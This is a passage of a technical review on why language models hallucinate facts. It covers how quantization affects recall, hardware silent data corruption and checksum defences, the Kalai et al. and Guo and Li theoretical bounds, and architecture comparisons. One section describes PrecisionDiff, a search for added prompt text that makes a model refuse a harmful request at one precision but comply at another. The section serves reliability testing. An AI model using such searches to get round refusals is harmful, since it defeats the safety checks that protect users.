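*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing closed-book facts. It had three models complete 9,696 short prompts, such as one that required the name of the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic (Satya Nadella). The table shows the share each model completed correctly.

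| Model | Original | 8 bits, bitsandbytes | 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 4 bits, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25% | 63.01% | 60.72% | 60.60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08% | 73.06% | 70.33% | 70.61% |
| Llama3-8B | 77.62% | 76.95% | 72.19% | 71.83% |

At 8 bits, the two Qwen models lost almost nothing and Llama3-8B lost less than a point. At 4 bits, the losses ranged from about two and a half points to nearly six. An average user would struggle to notice the smaller losses, but a five-point loss means hundreds more wrong completions in a test of this size.

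GPTQ gave less uniform results. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost about three points, but Qwen2.5-14B fell from 73.08% to 25.20%. That version still got 79% of capital cities right but only 2% of company CEOs, down from 58%. Two other 4-bit versions of the same model lost less than three points, so the number of bits alone cannot explain the drop. Something was probably wrong with that particular conversion. Llama3-8B scored 71.39% with GPTQ. The results label this version as 8-bit, but the paper's list of models identifies it as 4-bit, so it is weak evidence of a loss at 8 bits. Wang and colleagues conclude that no loss was severe enough to rule out quantization, which is reasonable for most of these versions but not for the Qwen2.5-14B version that scored 25.20%.

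Quantization affected some facts more than others. All versions of Qwen2.5-7B named every capital city correctly. On questions about people's mothers, the original scored only 39%, and the 4-bit versions scored between 32% and 34%. Similarly, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ACE-Compression* that quantized models with 7 to 70 billion weights retained broad academic knowledge modestly better than knowledge about particular characters. The difference was larger in models compressed by pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Slight changes to a model's weights are presumably more likely to make it lose facts that it only just got right originally.

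Losses are smaller on multiple-choice tests. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. MMLU accuracy was 63.50% at 16 bits and 63.43% at 8 bits, and the TruthfulQA scores were 54.79 and 54.81. Four 4-bit versions scored between 62.06% and 63.17% on MMLU, and the worst 3-bit version scored 59.31%. Some 5-bit versions averaged slightly higher than the original across all of Kurt's benchmarks, but he warns that such small gains may be noise.

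These tests are easier than writing a package name correctly. In multiple choice, the model only has to rank the right answer above the alternatives, but to write a package name it has to get every token right. If a name takes ten tokens and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, about 90% of its names will be correct. At 95%, only about 60% will be. These numbers are invented and the calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it shows how a small loss of accuracy per token can become a large loss per name.

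*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models by asking them to judge simple statements, such as whether a named city is in a named country. Llama-3.1-70B judged 98.03% correctly at 16 bits, 97.58% at 4 bits and 97.17% at 2 bits. Qwen2-72B went from 99.01% to 98.22% at 4 bits. Losses were larger on ambiguous or controversial claims, where Llama-3.1-70B fell from 79.32% to 74.87% at 4 bits. On the simple statements, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.17% to 68.48% with one 2-bit method and to 85.11% with another, so the method mattered as well as the number of bits.

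Fu and colleagues also had models write free answers to TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.11% of questions truthfully at 16 bits and about 59% at 4 bits, a difference of only a few questions out of 817. The older Llama-2-13B lost about three points. DoLa, a different way of choosing tokens, recovered part of this loss, raising one 4-bit version from 64.68% to 66.01%, compared with 67.84% for the original model without DoLa.

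The largest models in these tests also lost little accuracy, except at 2 bits, but the tests did not measure factual recall. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) compares versions of DeepSeek-V3 on mathematics, science and programming. Average accuracy was 1.35% lower at 4 bits and 14.66% lower at 2 bits than on the developer's own service, which already ran the model in an 8-bit format. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports a loss of 0.84% for a quantized DeepSeek-R1 on a range of practical tasks. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found no significant difference between bf16 and an 8-bit format on one of its tests of answering questions about long texts in the prompt.

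The measurements suggest that a competent conversion to 8 bits has little effect on factual accuracy, and that conversion to 4 bits lowers it by a few points, with larger drops for small models and for facts the original model had barely learned. Most of the measurements record only whether an answer was right, so they don't show whether a quantized model guesses or answers "I don't know" when it has lost a fact.

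### Searching for disagreements

An average can hide rare prompts on which a change of precision completely alters the outcome. To find such prompts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, built PrecisionDiff, a program that runs the same model at two precisions and searches for inputs on which the two versions behave differently. They tried it on refusals of harmful requests, searching for added text that makes the model refuse at one precision and comply at the other.

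Averaged over four models with seven billion weights each, PrecisionDiff found a disagreement between bf16 and fp16 in 84.0% of cases and needed an average of 63 rounds of searching. Between 16-bit and 8-bit integers, it found a disagreement in 99.5% of cases and needed an average of about 21 rounds.

These percentages measure how often the search succeeds, not how often users see a different answer. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 produces a disagreement. Someone who sends ten prompts a day would meet one about every 27 years, but a program that searches for such prompts could still find one nearly every time. To estimate the everyday rate, a tester would have to draw prompts from real use and run them at both precisions without optimizing them first.

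The refusal experiment also can't show which precision is more truthful, because it included no factual questions. For developers who check a model's safety in one format and then serve it in another, the practical lesson is that passing in bf16 does not guarantee the same behaviour in 8-bit, particularly when someone is actively looking for an exception.

### What more precision can restore

Lowering a model's numerical precision can add factual errors, and restoring the original precision removes them. The errors the original model already made remain, and those are usually far more numerous. In the recall test by Wang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B got 2,610 of the 9,696 completions wrong before quantization, and its 4-bit bitsandbytes version got 2,877 wrong. Restoring the original precision would therefore remove a net 267 errors and leave 2,610. For Llama3-8B, it would remove 526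 and leave 2,170.

Raising precision above bf16 offers even less. Papers on quantization often call the 16-bit original "full precision", although fp32 is more precise. Converting a bf16 weight to fp32 adds 16 zeros to the end and leaves its value unchanged. A developer may have kept a more exact copy of the weights from training, but Kurt's scores give little reason to expect much benefit from using it. Doubling the bits from 8 to 16 raised MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.02.

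Fp32 makes a model's internal arithmetic more exact, but in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues it left average accuracy on maths problems practically unchanged. They did not test factual questions, so a small gain there is possible. More exact arithmetic would still not correct an invented package name if the weights make that name clearly the most likely output. Even without quantization, the Qwen models invented between 30% and 46% of the packages they named on the Stack Overflow tasks.

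## Chips proposed as a remedy

Changing the chip is a more ambitious idea than restoring the precision of the numbers it works with. *Hardware-Level Solutions for AI Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Virani, 2026), a student poster from Metro State University, reviews proposals for better accelerators (chips built for AI), better memory management and "hardware-supported verification mechanisms". Virani suggests that these could make models more reliable by stabilizing the computation and stopping errors from spreading through the network. The poster's abstract contains no measurements and doesn't name the studies it reviews, so it describes the idea without providing evidence for it.

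The proposal to reduce hallucination with better chips confuses two kinds of error: a chip returning a different number from the one its instructions call for, and a model stating something false, such as giving June for a birthday in October. Better chips can prevent the wrong birthday only if a miscalculation caused it, so whether they would help depends on how often chips miscalculate and how that affects the answer.

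### How often chips miscalculate

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault. Most hardware failures are obvious because the machine crashes or reports an error. The usual cause of silent corruption is a defective or worn circuit, but radiation or unstable voltage can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1, in a chip that otherwise works. The TPU incident of 2025 was different because the chips carried out faulty instructions.

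In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested over a million processors at Alibaba Cloud and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 silently corrupted data. Tests before deployment caught about 90% of the faulty processors. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices and attributes the rate to the denser circuits of AI chips.

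*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At that rate, a single GPU would average more than 200 years between incidents, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures from other companies. Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs and traced 1.4% of the failures to silent corruption in GPUs, or about one case every eight days. Google reported one every week or two on its TPUs.

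Individual chips vary widely around these averages. Zheng and colleagues tested 23 defective GPUs by repeating the calculations that had exposed each fault. Some gave wrong results every time, others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs.

### What a miscalculation does to an answer

Real faults are too rare to study easily, so researchers usually create them. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit each time a model answered a question, in either a stored weight or an intermediate result. They ran 13 tests on three models, each with roughly four to nine billion weights. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on four of the tests, with the most harmful type and timing of fault for each.

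| Test | No fault | One fault in every answer |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.78% | 60.35% |
| ARC (school science) | 76.31% | 73.41% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.71% | 79.47% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43% | 37.43% |

TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring factual hallucination, although here the models only had to choose among given answers. Flipping a bit in every answer lowered their scores by 2.43 points. Perfect hardware would prevent that drop, but 37% of the answers would still be wrong.

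In normal use, hardly any answers involve a chip fault. In a deliberately pessimistic case, one chip in a thousand is defective, nobody notices, each answer needs eight chips, and a defective chip ruins every answer it touches. Out of a million TruthfulQA questions, about 8,000 would then involve a defective chip, and the models would have answered about 5,000 of those correctly with working chips. They would get about 372,000 of the million wrong even if every chip worked perfectly.

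A single flipped bit usually does little damage because later layers of the network tend to reduce the resulting error. The main exception in the fp16 format is the highest bit of the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size. Flipping it can multiply a small number by 65,536. On BoolQ, this reduced one model's accuracy to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

Real defects may do more or less harm than these artificial ones. In Alibaba's processors, the flipped bits were more often in the fraction, where they change a number only slightly. But Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that occasionally returned infinity or nearly zero when the correct result was about −8.58 × 10²⁰.

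In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits at random throughout a model's weights, at rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. They tested only competition mathematics and programming. They use "hallucination" for corrupted output of any kind. At the lowest rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but badly reasoned. At higher rates, the models mixed languages, stopped early or produced meaningless strings of tokens. In programming, all the corrupted answers were meaningless strings once the rate exceeded one in a billion.

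A model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one in a billion would flip about 112 of them. Wen and colleagues give a typical rate for error-corrected data-centre memory of at most one in 100 billion, or at most about one flipped bit in the whole model. The fluent but badly reasoned answers show that a hardware fault can produce a plausible mistake, but mathematics and programming problems can't measure how often a fault produces a false statement about the world.

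### Checking the arithmetic

The simplest protection is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the work. A checksum takes less computation. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying a table of intermediate results, *A*, by a table of weights, *W*. If the rows of *A* are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of *W* are (5, 6) and (7, 8), then the rows of the product are (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its columns add up to 62 and 72.

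The chip can also get these totals with less computation. It adds up the columns of *A*, which gives (4, 6), and multiplies that row by *W*, which gives (62, 72). If a fault had turned the 22 into 23, the second column of the product would add up to 73 instead of 72, which would reveal the fault. Even with thousands of rows, the check adds only one row to the multiplication.

The two sets of totals agree whatever numbers *W* contains, so the method works for any model but can't check facts. If training has left a model with weights that make June the most likely month for an October birthday, the totals still match and the model answers "June". The main objection to hardware as a cure for hallucination is that computing a wrongly learned association exactly still gives a wrong answer.

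Checksums can have low enough overhead for wide use. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a circuit that uses a single check to cover a whole attention layer, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. The circuit adds 5.3% to chip area and less than 1.9% to energy use. A version for existing GPUs, *FT-Transformer* (2025), adds an average overhead of 13.9% to attention. These figures measure the overhead of catching faults, not factual accuracy.

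Huang and colleagues did measure the effect on answers, though mainly in reasoning, mathematics and programming. Checking about 31% of the matrix multiplication recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. They also generated the first token twice and started again if the two copies differed. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.37%. At best, either method restores the accuracy the model would have on a chip without faults.

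Another of their protections performs some of the multiplications in 8-bit integers, which withstand flipped bits better than fp16, but it can reduce accuracy when faults are rare. On ARC, it raised one model's accuracy from 81.76% to 83.01% when every answer had a fault, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when none did. On those figures, it raises accuracy overall only if more than about 39% of answers have a fault, far more than would occur in any working data centre.

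Checking matters more during training, because a fault there can change the weights permanently. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced intermittent faults into pretraining and found brief spikes in the loss, a measure of prediction error, and lasting changes in the weights. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs on one ByteDance cluster that all started from the same saved model. The loss spiked at different points in six of them, and the engineers eventually traced the problem to defective hardware.

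ByteDance now looks for such faults during training. The system that Lei and colleagues describe uses checksums and other quick comparisons to find suspicious results, then confirms them by repeating the computations and comparing the outputs bit by bit. This slowed training by 0.86%. The system identified all eight machines with known faults, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests took hours and identified two. Ordinary bf16 rounding can make checksums disagree even on a healthy chip, so the system adds up its totals in higher-precision fp32. With bf16 totals, faults had to be about 10,000 times larger before the system detected them as reliably.

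This is good evidence that hardware checks protect training runs, which cost millions of dollars. It doesn't show that the checks make the finished model more truthful, because Lei and colleagues counted faults rather than false answers.

### Processors that work with probabilities

Some proposed processors would attach a range or a probability distribution to every number, whereas a checksum only classes a result as right or wrong. If one side of a rectangle measures between 1.9 and 2.1 metres and the other between 2.9 and 3.1, such a processor would give the area as between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres. This is useful for sensor readings, which are already uncertain.

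In a language model, by contrast, the tokens of a question are exact and the weights are fixed numbers, so the only uncertainty the processor can track is rounding error. A model may be badly wrong about a birthday even though rounding has hardly affected its scores. Simple ranges also tend to grow too wide over a long calculation. If *x* lies between 1 and 2, a processor that treats each appearance of *x* separately will calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero.

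The method would be more useful if the developer trained a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, because the spread of the results would then show how much plausible versions of the model disagree. A wide spread on a question about someone's birthday could be a reason to abstain, but a misconception that every version had learned would still produce a narrow spread. The information about disagreement would come from training, and the processor would make it easier to compute.

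Other designs use circuits that fluctuate randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds, so that the hardware draws samples from a probability distribution. In an ordinary language model, software already does this when it picks each token, and this step is a tiny part of the computation. A perfect random circuit would follow the model's probabilities exactly, even where they favour a wrong answer, such as the wrong month in a date.

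A developer doesn't need to build a chip to test whether either idea improves factual accuracy. An ordinary GPU can run several versions of the weights or draw as many samples as needed, only more slowly. If the error rate doesn't fall on the GPU, a chip that performs the same calculation more efficiently won't reduce it either.

### Faster memory for retrieval

Retrieval hardware is more directly connected to facts because it can help give the model a correct document. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and find the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The vectors for 100 million passages, with 1,000 two-byte numbers each, take up 200 gigabytes. Reading them all takes 20 seconds from storage that delivers 10 gigabytes a second, but a tenth of a second from memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second.

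Search software usually examines only the most promising part of the collection, so it sometimes misses the best passage. Faster memory or storage lets it examine more passages in the same time, or search a larger collection. This can correct a wrong answer if the missing passage contained the fact and the model reports it correctly. If the faster system returns the same passages as before, the model gets no new information and the only benefit is speed. A test of such hardware therefore has to compare the accuracy of the final answers, because searches per second measure only speed.

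### What cheaper computation can buy

The best argument for hardware is that a chip can make it affordable to run a larger model, let it reason for longer, generate several answers to the same question or make more searches, even if the chip itself does not check facts.

In *HADES*, Yang, Jin and Xu (2024) propose an accelerator with built-in support for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. The check compares the draft with the large model's own probabilities and does not test whether the text is true. Standard speculative decoding leaves those probabilities unchanged, so users get answers of the same quality sooner. Yang and colleagues claim gains in speed and energy efficiency. Any gain in accuracy would depend on how a provider used the time and energy saved.

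Using the memory saved by lower precision to run a larger model can help a great deal. In the recall test from *Through a Compressed Lens*, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B beat the 16-bit Qwen2.5-7B by about seven points while using about half as much memory for its weights. A chip that handles 4-bit numbers well can therefore improve accuracy despite less exact arithmetic, because the provider can fit a model that recalls more facts into the same memory.

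Generating several answers and keeping the most common one is less certain to help. Suppose a model gets a particular question right on 60% of independent attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. The most common of 11 answers will be right about 75% of the time. If the model gets the question right on only 40% of attempts, the most common answer will be right only about 25% of the time, despite using 11 times the computation of a single answer.

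## Rare facts and the limits of pretraining

Extra attempts help little with rare facts, because a model that never learned a fact can only guess each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each model invented a different title and gave the wrong year. But large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. In September 2025, the same researchers published a proof that explains the difference. It shows why pretraining leads a base model to state falsehoods about rare facts even if every sentence in the training data is true.

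### From writing text to judging it

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites true documents from its training data word for word. But both are bad at matching the probabilities of text in general, which is what pretraining rewards. The proof therefore has to show that a model that does this well will also make errors.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They turn a base model into a judge by a simple rule: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. If this judge makes many mistakes, the model will also write many false statements. The exact relationship is

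err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err is the model's error rate, the probability that it writes a statement from *E*.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half of statements drawn at random from *E*. The threshold is 1/|E|.
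- δ compares the model with its training data. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of the training data that those statements make up.

This example uses one person whose birthday is not in the training data and leaves out "I don't know" for now. *V* contains one date and *E* contains 364. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge calls every date false. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

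The general proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake, the share of false statements that pass the threshold and the share of the training data that fails it. Their sum is twice err_iiv. Each false statement that passes has a probability above 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all false statements pass, the model writes one of them more than a tenth of the time. If a tenth of the training data fails, the model also puts about a tenth of its own probability below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, and the rest is the probability of writing something false.

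The bound has the same form for questions and answers, but |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Why a base model doesn't simply abstain

The bound does not constrain a model that always says "I don't know", because δ is too large. Suppose "I don't know" counts as valid but the training data always gives a date. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, but that answer never appears in the training data, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

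Pretraining tends to reduce this mismatch because the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of the training data but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Scaling up all their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss under this kind of rescaling, so δ is zero once the loss has reached a minimum.

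A small δ is a weak form of calibration that doesn't require knowledge. For example, the model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates had a δ of zero. A base model abstains about as often as the writers of its training data did, which is rarely, because people seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is more useful with an estimate of how many facts a model is missing. Nobody can count the birthdays absent from a corpus, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates their share from the birthdays that appear in it exactly once.

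Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the collection. If the naturalist removes one at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 include none of its species. By the same reasoning, the next butterfly the naturalist catches has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the collection.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) first connected this estimate to hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues extended their result to questions and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The 20% is an estimate of how often a question will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw, not of how often the model forgets a birthday it saw once. It assumes that people come up in questions as often as they do in the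 training data. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing an unseen birthday correctly.

The full theorem has some correction terms. Write sr for the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data, and *N* for the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0%. With one million examples it guarantees only 7.7%, so the bound is weak for small datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated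 model can achieve on facts of this kind.

### What post-training can undo

The singleton result assumes that the base model is calibrated, that the facts follow no pattern and that the training data contains no errors.

Post-training can undo the calibration. It doesn't aim to match the training text, so a developer can reward "I don't know" even where people rarely wrote it. This raises δ, and the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. In practice it often doesn't, partly because most tests reward guessing.

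Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, and no later training can change that. A model that has learned addition can work out a sum it has never seen, but it cannot work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. It has to get the date through further training or retrieval.

The result is conservative because it assumes error-free data. Real training data contains mistakes and half-truths, which models repeat, so a real base model would probably do worse than the bound. Post-training has reduced some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

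### When the model has seen the fact but lacks memory

A model can avoid making up birthdays by abstaining when it hasn't learned the answer, but to do this it must be able to tell which birthdays it has learned. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, ICML 2026) shows that making this distinction also takes memory.

A simplified version of the problem treats every claim outside a finite list of known facts as false, even if it is true. A model with enough memory could then accept everything on the list and reject everything else. The training data is perfect and no question requires guessing about something unseen, so any errors come from limited memory.

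The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The facts are random and vastly outnumbered by false claims. Memory means the number of bits the weights hold about which claims are facts. Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory per fact is the KL divergence between the model's confidence scores on facts and its scores on false claims. The more sharply the scores separate the two, the more memory the model needs. This result belongs to rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that relates memory to error.

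When memory is limited and the score is the usual logarithmic loss, a model's best strategy is to give all facts and a small share *q* of false claims the same high confidence, and to give all other false claims a confidence of zero. This scores better than forgetting some facts or becoming less confident about everything. The model needs log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit halves the share of false claims that it accepts.

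A table of fingerprints works in a similar way. Suppose a program has to recognise 10,000 valid 13-digit identity numbers. To save space, it stores only a 10-bit code calculated from each. When someone enters a number, the program looks up the row where that number would be and compares the codes. A valid number always matches, but an invalid one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching by accident, and the program then accepts it as firmly as a valid one. There are ten trillion possible numbers, so it would accept nearly ten billion invalid ones. To rule out every invalid number, it would need about 31 bits per valid number, and that requirement grows with the number of possible claims.

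### Can the model abstain on the false claims?

In Guo and Li's optimal model, accepting only claims above some level of confidence does not help, because the accepted falsehoods have the same confidence as the facts. A threshold high enough to reject the falsehoods also rejects every fact.

A developer could instead train the model for yes-or-no decisions and allow it to reject some facts. Guo and Li give the memory cost for that case too. If the model rejects a share *a* of the facts and accepts a share *q* of the false claims, the minimum number of bits per fact is

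(1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/*q*) + *a* log₂(*a*/(1 − *q*))

The table shows what this formula allows at 10 bits per fact.

| Facts rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | 1 in about 3,200 |
| 50% | 1 in about 4.2 million |

On these figures, abstention can be very effective against hallucination, but it can also sacrifice many facts. The model at the bottom of the table accepts few falsehoods because it stores only half the facts it could have and uses the freed memory to store them more exactly. The developer has to build this in during training. A model that has already used its memory to store short fingerprints of every fact can't get the same result by refusing half of all claims at random, because it would lose half the facts and still accept one false claim in 2,048.

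A model with finite memory and an unlimited number of possible claims to judge can avoid accepting any falsehoods only by rejecting every claim. Guo and Li see the same trade-off in existing models that confidently state falsehoods and also refuse questions they could have answered.

It is hard to tell how much this matters for a large commercial model. The formula doesn't show how many bits such a model uses to store a particular birthday, though a fact that appears in thousands of documents presumably gets plenty. At 30 bits per fact, the model would accept about one in a billion false claims. The theorem also concerns judging claims from an enormous set, whereas a question about a named person's birthday has only 365 candidate answers. The theorem is therefore better evidence that abstention involves a tradeoff than of how large that tradeoff is.

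Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. In the model with one parameter per string, some false strings received the same high confidence as true ones, as the theory predicts. The scores carried only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors the model made. The model's estimated memory was close to 2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per fact, the formula implies that about a quarter of all false strings would score as true.

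They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion weights, on 10,000 facts at a time, using either 13-digit numbers or the ISBNs of real books. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In 12 runs, the results were within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and error. The additional weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, so a model can have much less memory available for facts of one kind than its number of weights suggests.

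### Changing the architecture

Some errors do come from the design of the model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Because it uses only the words "out of", it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise for "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

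DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and found the single D. A better model can fix this kind of error because the answer, unlike a person's birthday, can be worked out from the question.

Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, compared hallucination in standard transformers, recurrent models and hybrids of the two. A transformer uses attention to draw on every earlier token, while a recurrent model compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new one. They tested models with up to 70 billion weights on 20 tasks, some of which measured truth about the world and others faithfulness to a text or instruction. Neither the transformers nor the recurrent and hybrid models hallucinated more overall.

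The differences on individual tasks were large. Recurrent and hybrid models did badly on PopQA, which asks closed-book questions about little-known subjects. The recurrent FalconMamba got 0.7% right, against 17.5% for Falcon, an attention model of similar size. The hybrid Jamba got 0.4%, against 31.9% for Mixtral. But FalconMamba's average over all the closed-book tests was higher than Falcon's, 39.9 against 33.0. PopQA answers had to match the expected answer exactly, so some may have been marked wrong only because of their wording, though a model could also know almost nothing about rare subjects and still do well elsewhere. The differences within Google's Gemma family are easier to believe. The hybrid RecurrentGemma scored 7.6% with two billion weights and 16.0% with nine billion, while Gemma2 models of the same sizes scored 13.6% and 18.2%.

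The order reversed on MemoTrap, where a model must end a well-known proverb in an unusual way. FalconMamba scored 58.8 and Falcon 38.9, apparently because the recurrent model was less likely to recite the familiar ending. It followed the instruction more faithfully, but that doesn't make a model more likely to give a correct birthday.

These models also differed in their training data, so Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Meta's LLaMA3-8B. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with recurrent ones and trained the new layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to their untrained state and retrained them. The table shows average scores out of 100.

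| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Factuality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.14 | 37.60 |
| 25% of attention layers reset | 43.16 | 31.40 |
| 25% replaced with recurrent layers | 42.85 | 35.74 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 38.98 | 30.30 |
| 50% replaced with recurrent layers | 39.08 | 34.32 |

Huang and colleagues write that the recurrent layers appear to regain the lost performance. These layers did recover most of the lost faithfulness at 25% and about half at 50%. On factuality, however, the two types of layer were practically equal, and both fell well short of the original model. Factuality depended on how many trained layers the experiment had wiped out. Designing a different kind of layer therefore looks like a poor way to give a model more facts.

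### Changing the size, the data or the objective

Size has a clearer effect. In the same tests, factuality rose with the number of weights, whatever the architecture. Scores rose from 42.5 for LLaMA2-7B to 53.7 for LLaMA2-70B, and from 35.0 for the smallest Gemma2 to 53.9 for the largest. Even a tenfold increase in size left many factual tasks unsolved, but the larger models knew more and were not merely more cautious.

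Better data should help too. LLaMA3-8B scored 48.1 on factuality, almost six points more than the slightly smaller LLaMA2-7B. Meta trained the newer model on much more text but also made other changes, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the data.

The singleton result suggests that the most helpful data would be new documents about people missing from the corpus, because they would reduce the number of birthdays a model has to guess. Duplicating every existing document would leave no birthday that appears only once, but it wouldn't reduce the guessing, because it would add no information about anyone new. The theorem doesn't apply to such a corpus, since it assumes independently drawn examples. Repetition might still help the model retain facts that are already there.

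Further training on particular facts has mixed support. Guo and Li expect it to help because the model would tend to use more of its memory for those facts. But according to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. A developer who adds facts this way would have to keep measuring errors on other questions and know when to stop.

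There is less evidence on changing the training objective. Guo and Li varied how heavily the loss counted mistakes on true strings relative to false ones. When mistakes on true strings counted more, the small models recognised more true strings but also accepted far more false ones, and they stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training emphasise rejecting false claims.

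This advice would be difficult to apply to ordinary pretraining, because the corpus doesn't label false statements and the developer would have to produce them. The experiment shows that the objective can change the balance between forgetting and false acceptance, but its models had at most 33,085 parameters and only classified strings. It is not known whether the same change would help a large model that also has to write prose.

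### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers have tried to prove that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Xu and colleagues (2024) base their argument on the theory of computation. Guo and Li group this work with other papers that treat a language model as a computable function, one that a program can calculate.

The argument starts with numbered lists of all possible models and all questions. The right answer to question 1 is defined as anything except model 1's reply, the right answer to question 2 as anything except model 2's reply, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. The logic is sound, but it makes the right answers depend on what the models reply, whereas real facts such as birthdays do not. The argument also counts every reply other than the right answer as a failure, including "I don't know".

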